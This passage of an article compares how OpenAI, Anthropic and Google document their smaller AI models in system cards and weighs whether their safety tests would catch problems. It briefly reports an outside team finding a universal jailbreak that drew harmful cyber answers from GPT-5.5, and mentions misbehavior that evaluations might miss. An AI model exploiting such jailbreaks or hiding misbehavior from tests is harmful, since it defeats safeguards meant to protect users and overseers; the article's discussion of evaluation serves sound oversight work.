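OpenAI has published even less than Anthropic about a model behind the frontier. In April 2025, it released GPT-4.1 without a system card and told the news site TechCrunch that it was not a frontier model. Google gave its smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite models their own model cards that year, but these were far shorter than Anthropic's full cards.

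OpenAI published a system card in 2026 for GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, according to the technology website Tech Jack Solutions. The site also reports that the research group Epoch AI had finished its independent evaluation of the more powerful GPT-5.5 Pro but had given no date for evaluating Instant. So at least one outside evaluator also evaluated the stronger model first, although far more people use the default one.

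GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 but uses much more computing power for each answer. OpenAI tests Pro separately only where it thinks the difference matters. Mowshowitz thought this was fine in most cases, but noted that Pro did much better on one test of biochemistry knowledge, scoring 39% against GPT-5.5's 32%. OpenAI's charts also left out the previous Pro version, so he couldn't tell how much of Pro's lead was new.

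For dangerous capabilities, Anthropic uses results from Opus 5.5, the stronger model, to draw conclusions about Sonnet 5.5. This is less risky than using a weaker version's results to judge a stronger one, as OpenAI does with Pro. OpenAI reduces that risk by testing Pro directly on many of the dangerous capabilities.

Mowshowitz called the GPT-5.5 card "stingy" just after reading Anthropic's cards for Mythos and Opus 4.7. His main worry was that OpenAI's tests might not reliably catch a dangerous skill in one narrow area, or misbehavior that doesn't show up in everyday use. He did think they would have caught a very large jump in overall ability.

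It is better to judge the Sonnet 5.5 card by whether its tests would have caught a problem than by its length. The honesty tests do well by this standard because they found faults that Sonnet 5.5's rank would not have predicted. For attacks on agents and attempts to break the cyber filters, the judgment depends on whether the card reports results from testing Sonnet 5.5 itself.

A sparse card can also contain evidence that a long one lacks, and readers can learn more about a model's protections from a few sentences on outside testing than from many pages of a developer's own scores. OpenAI reported that experts at the AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single method that got harmful answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from confirming that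 the final version worked.

Mowshowitz would like every AI company to run every test that any of them runs. One of his readers replied that a test is more likely to leak into training data and become useless as more organizations handle it. A smaller shared set of tests might be a reasonable compromise. If every developer ran it on every release, readers could compare Sonnet 5.5 with other companies' everyday models, even if the cards were short.

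### Reactions to the condensed card

The condensed card seems to have drawn little public comment. Willison's launch-day post does not mention it. 24/7 Wall St. wrote about the model's benchmark score and token use. Constantin wrote more about safety, but mainly about the new filters.

This silence is weak evidence that people approve. Reporters had a new model to describe, and OpenAI held its developer conference the next day. Readers may also not notice a missing test or section until they need it.

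The closest thing to a direct reaction came three months earlier, when Mowshowitz wrote that the streamlined welfare assessment of Sonnet 5 made him sad, though he understood the reason for it. He was talking about one section of an otherwise full card, so his comment is only a hint of what he would think of a card condensed throughout.
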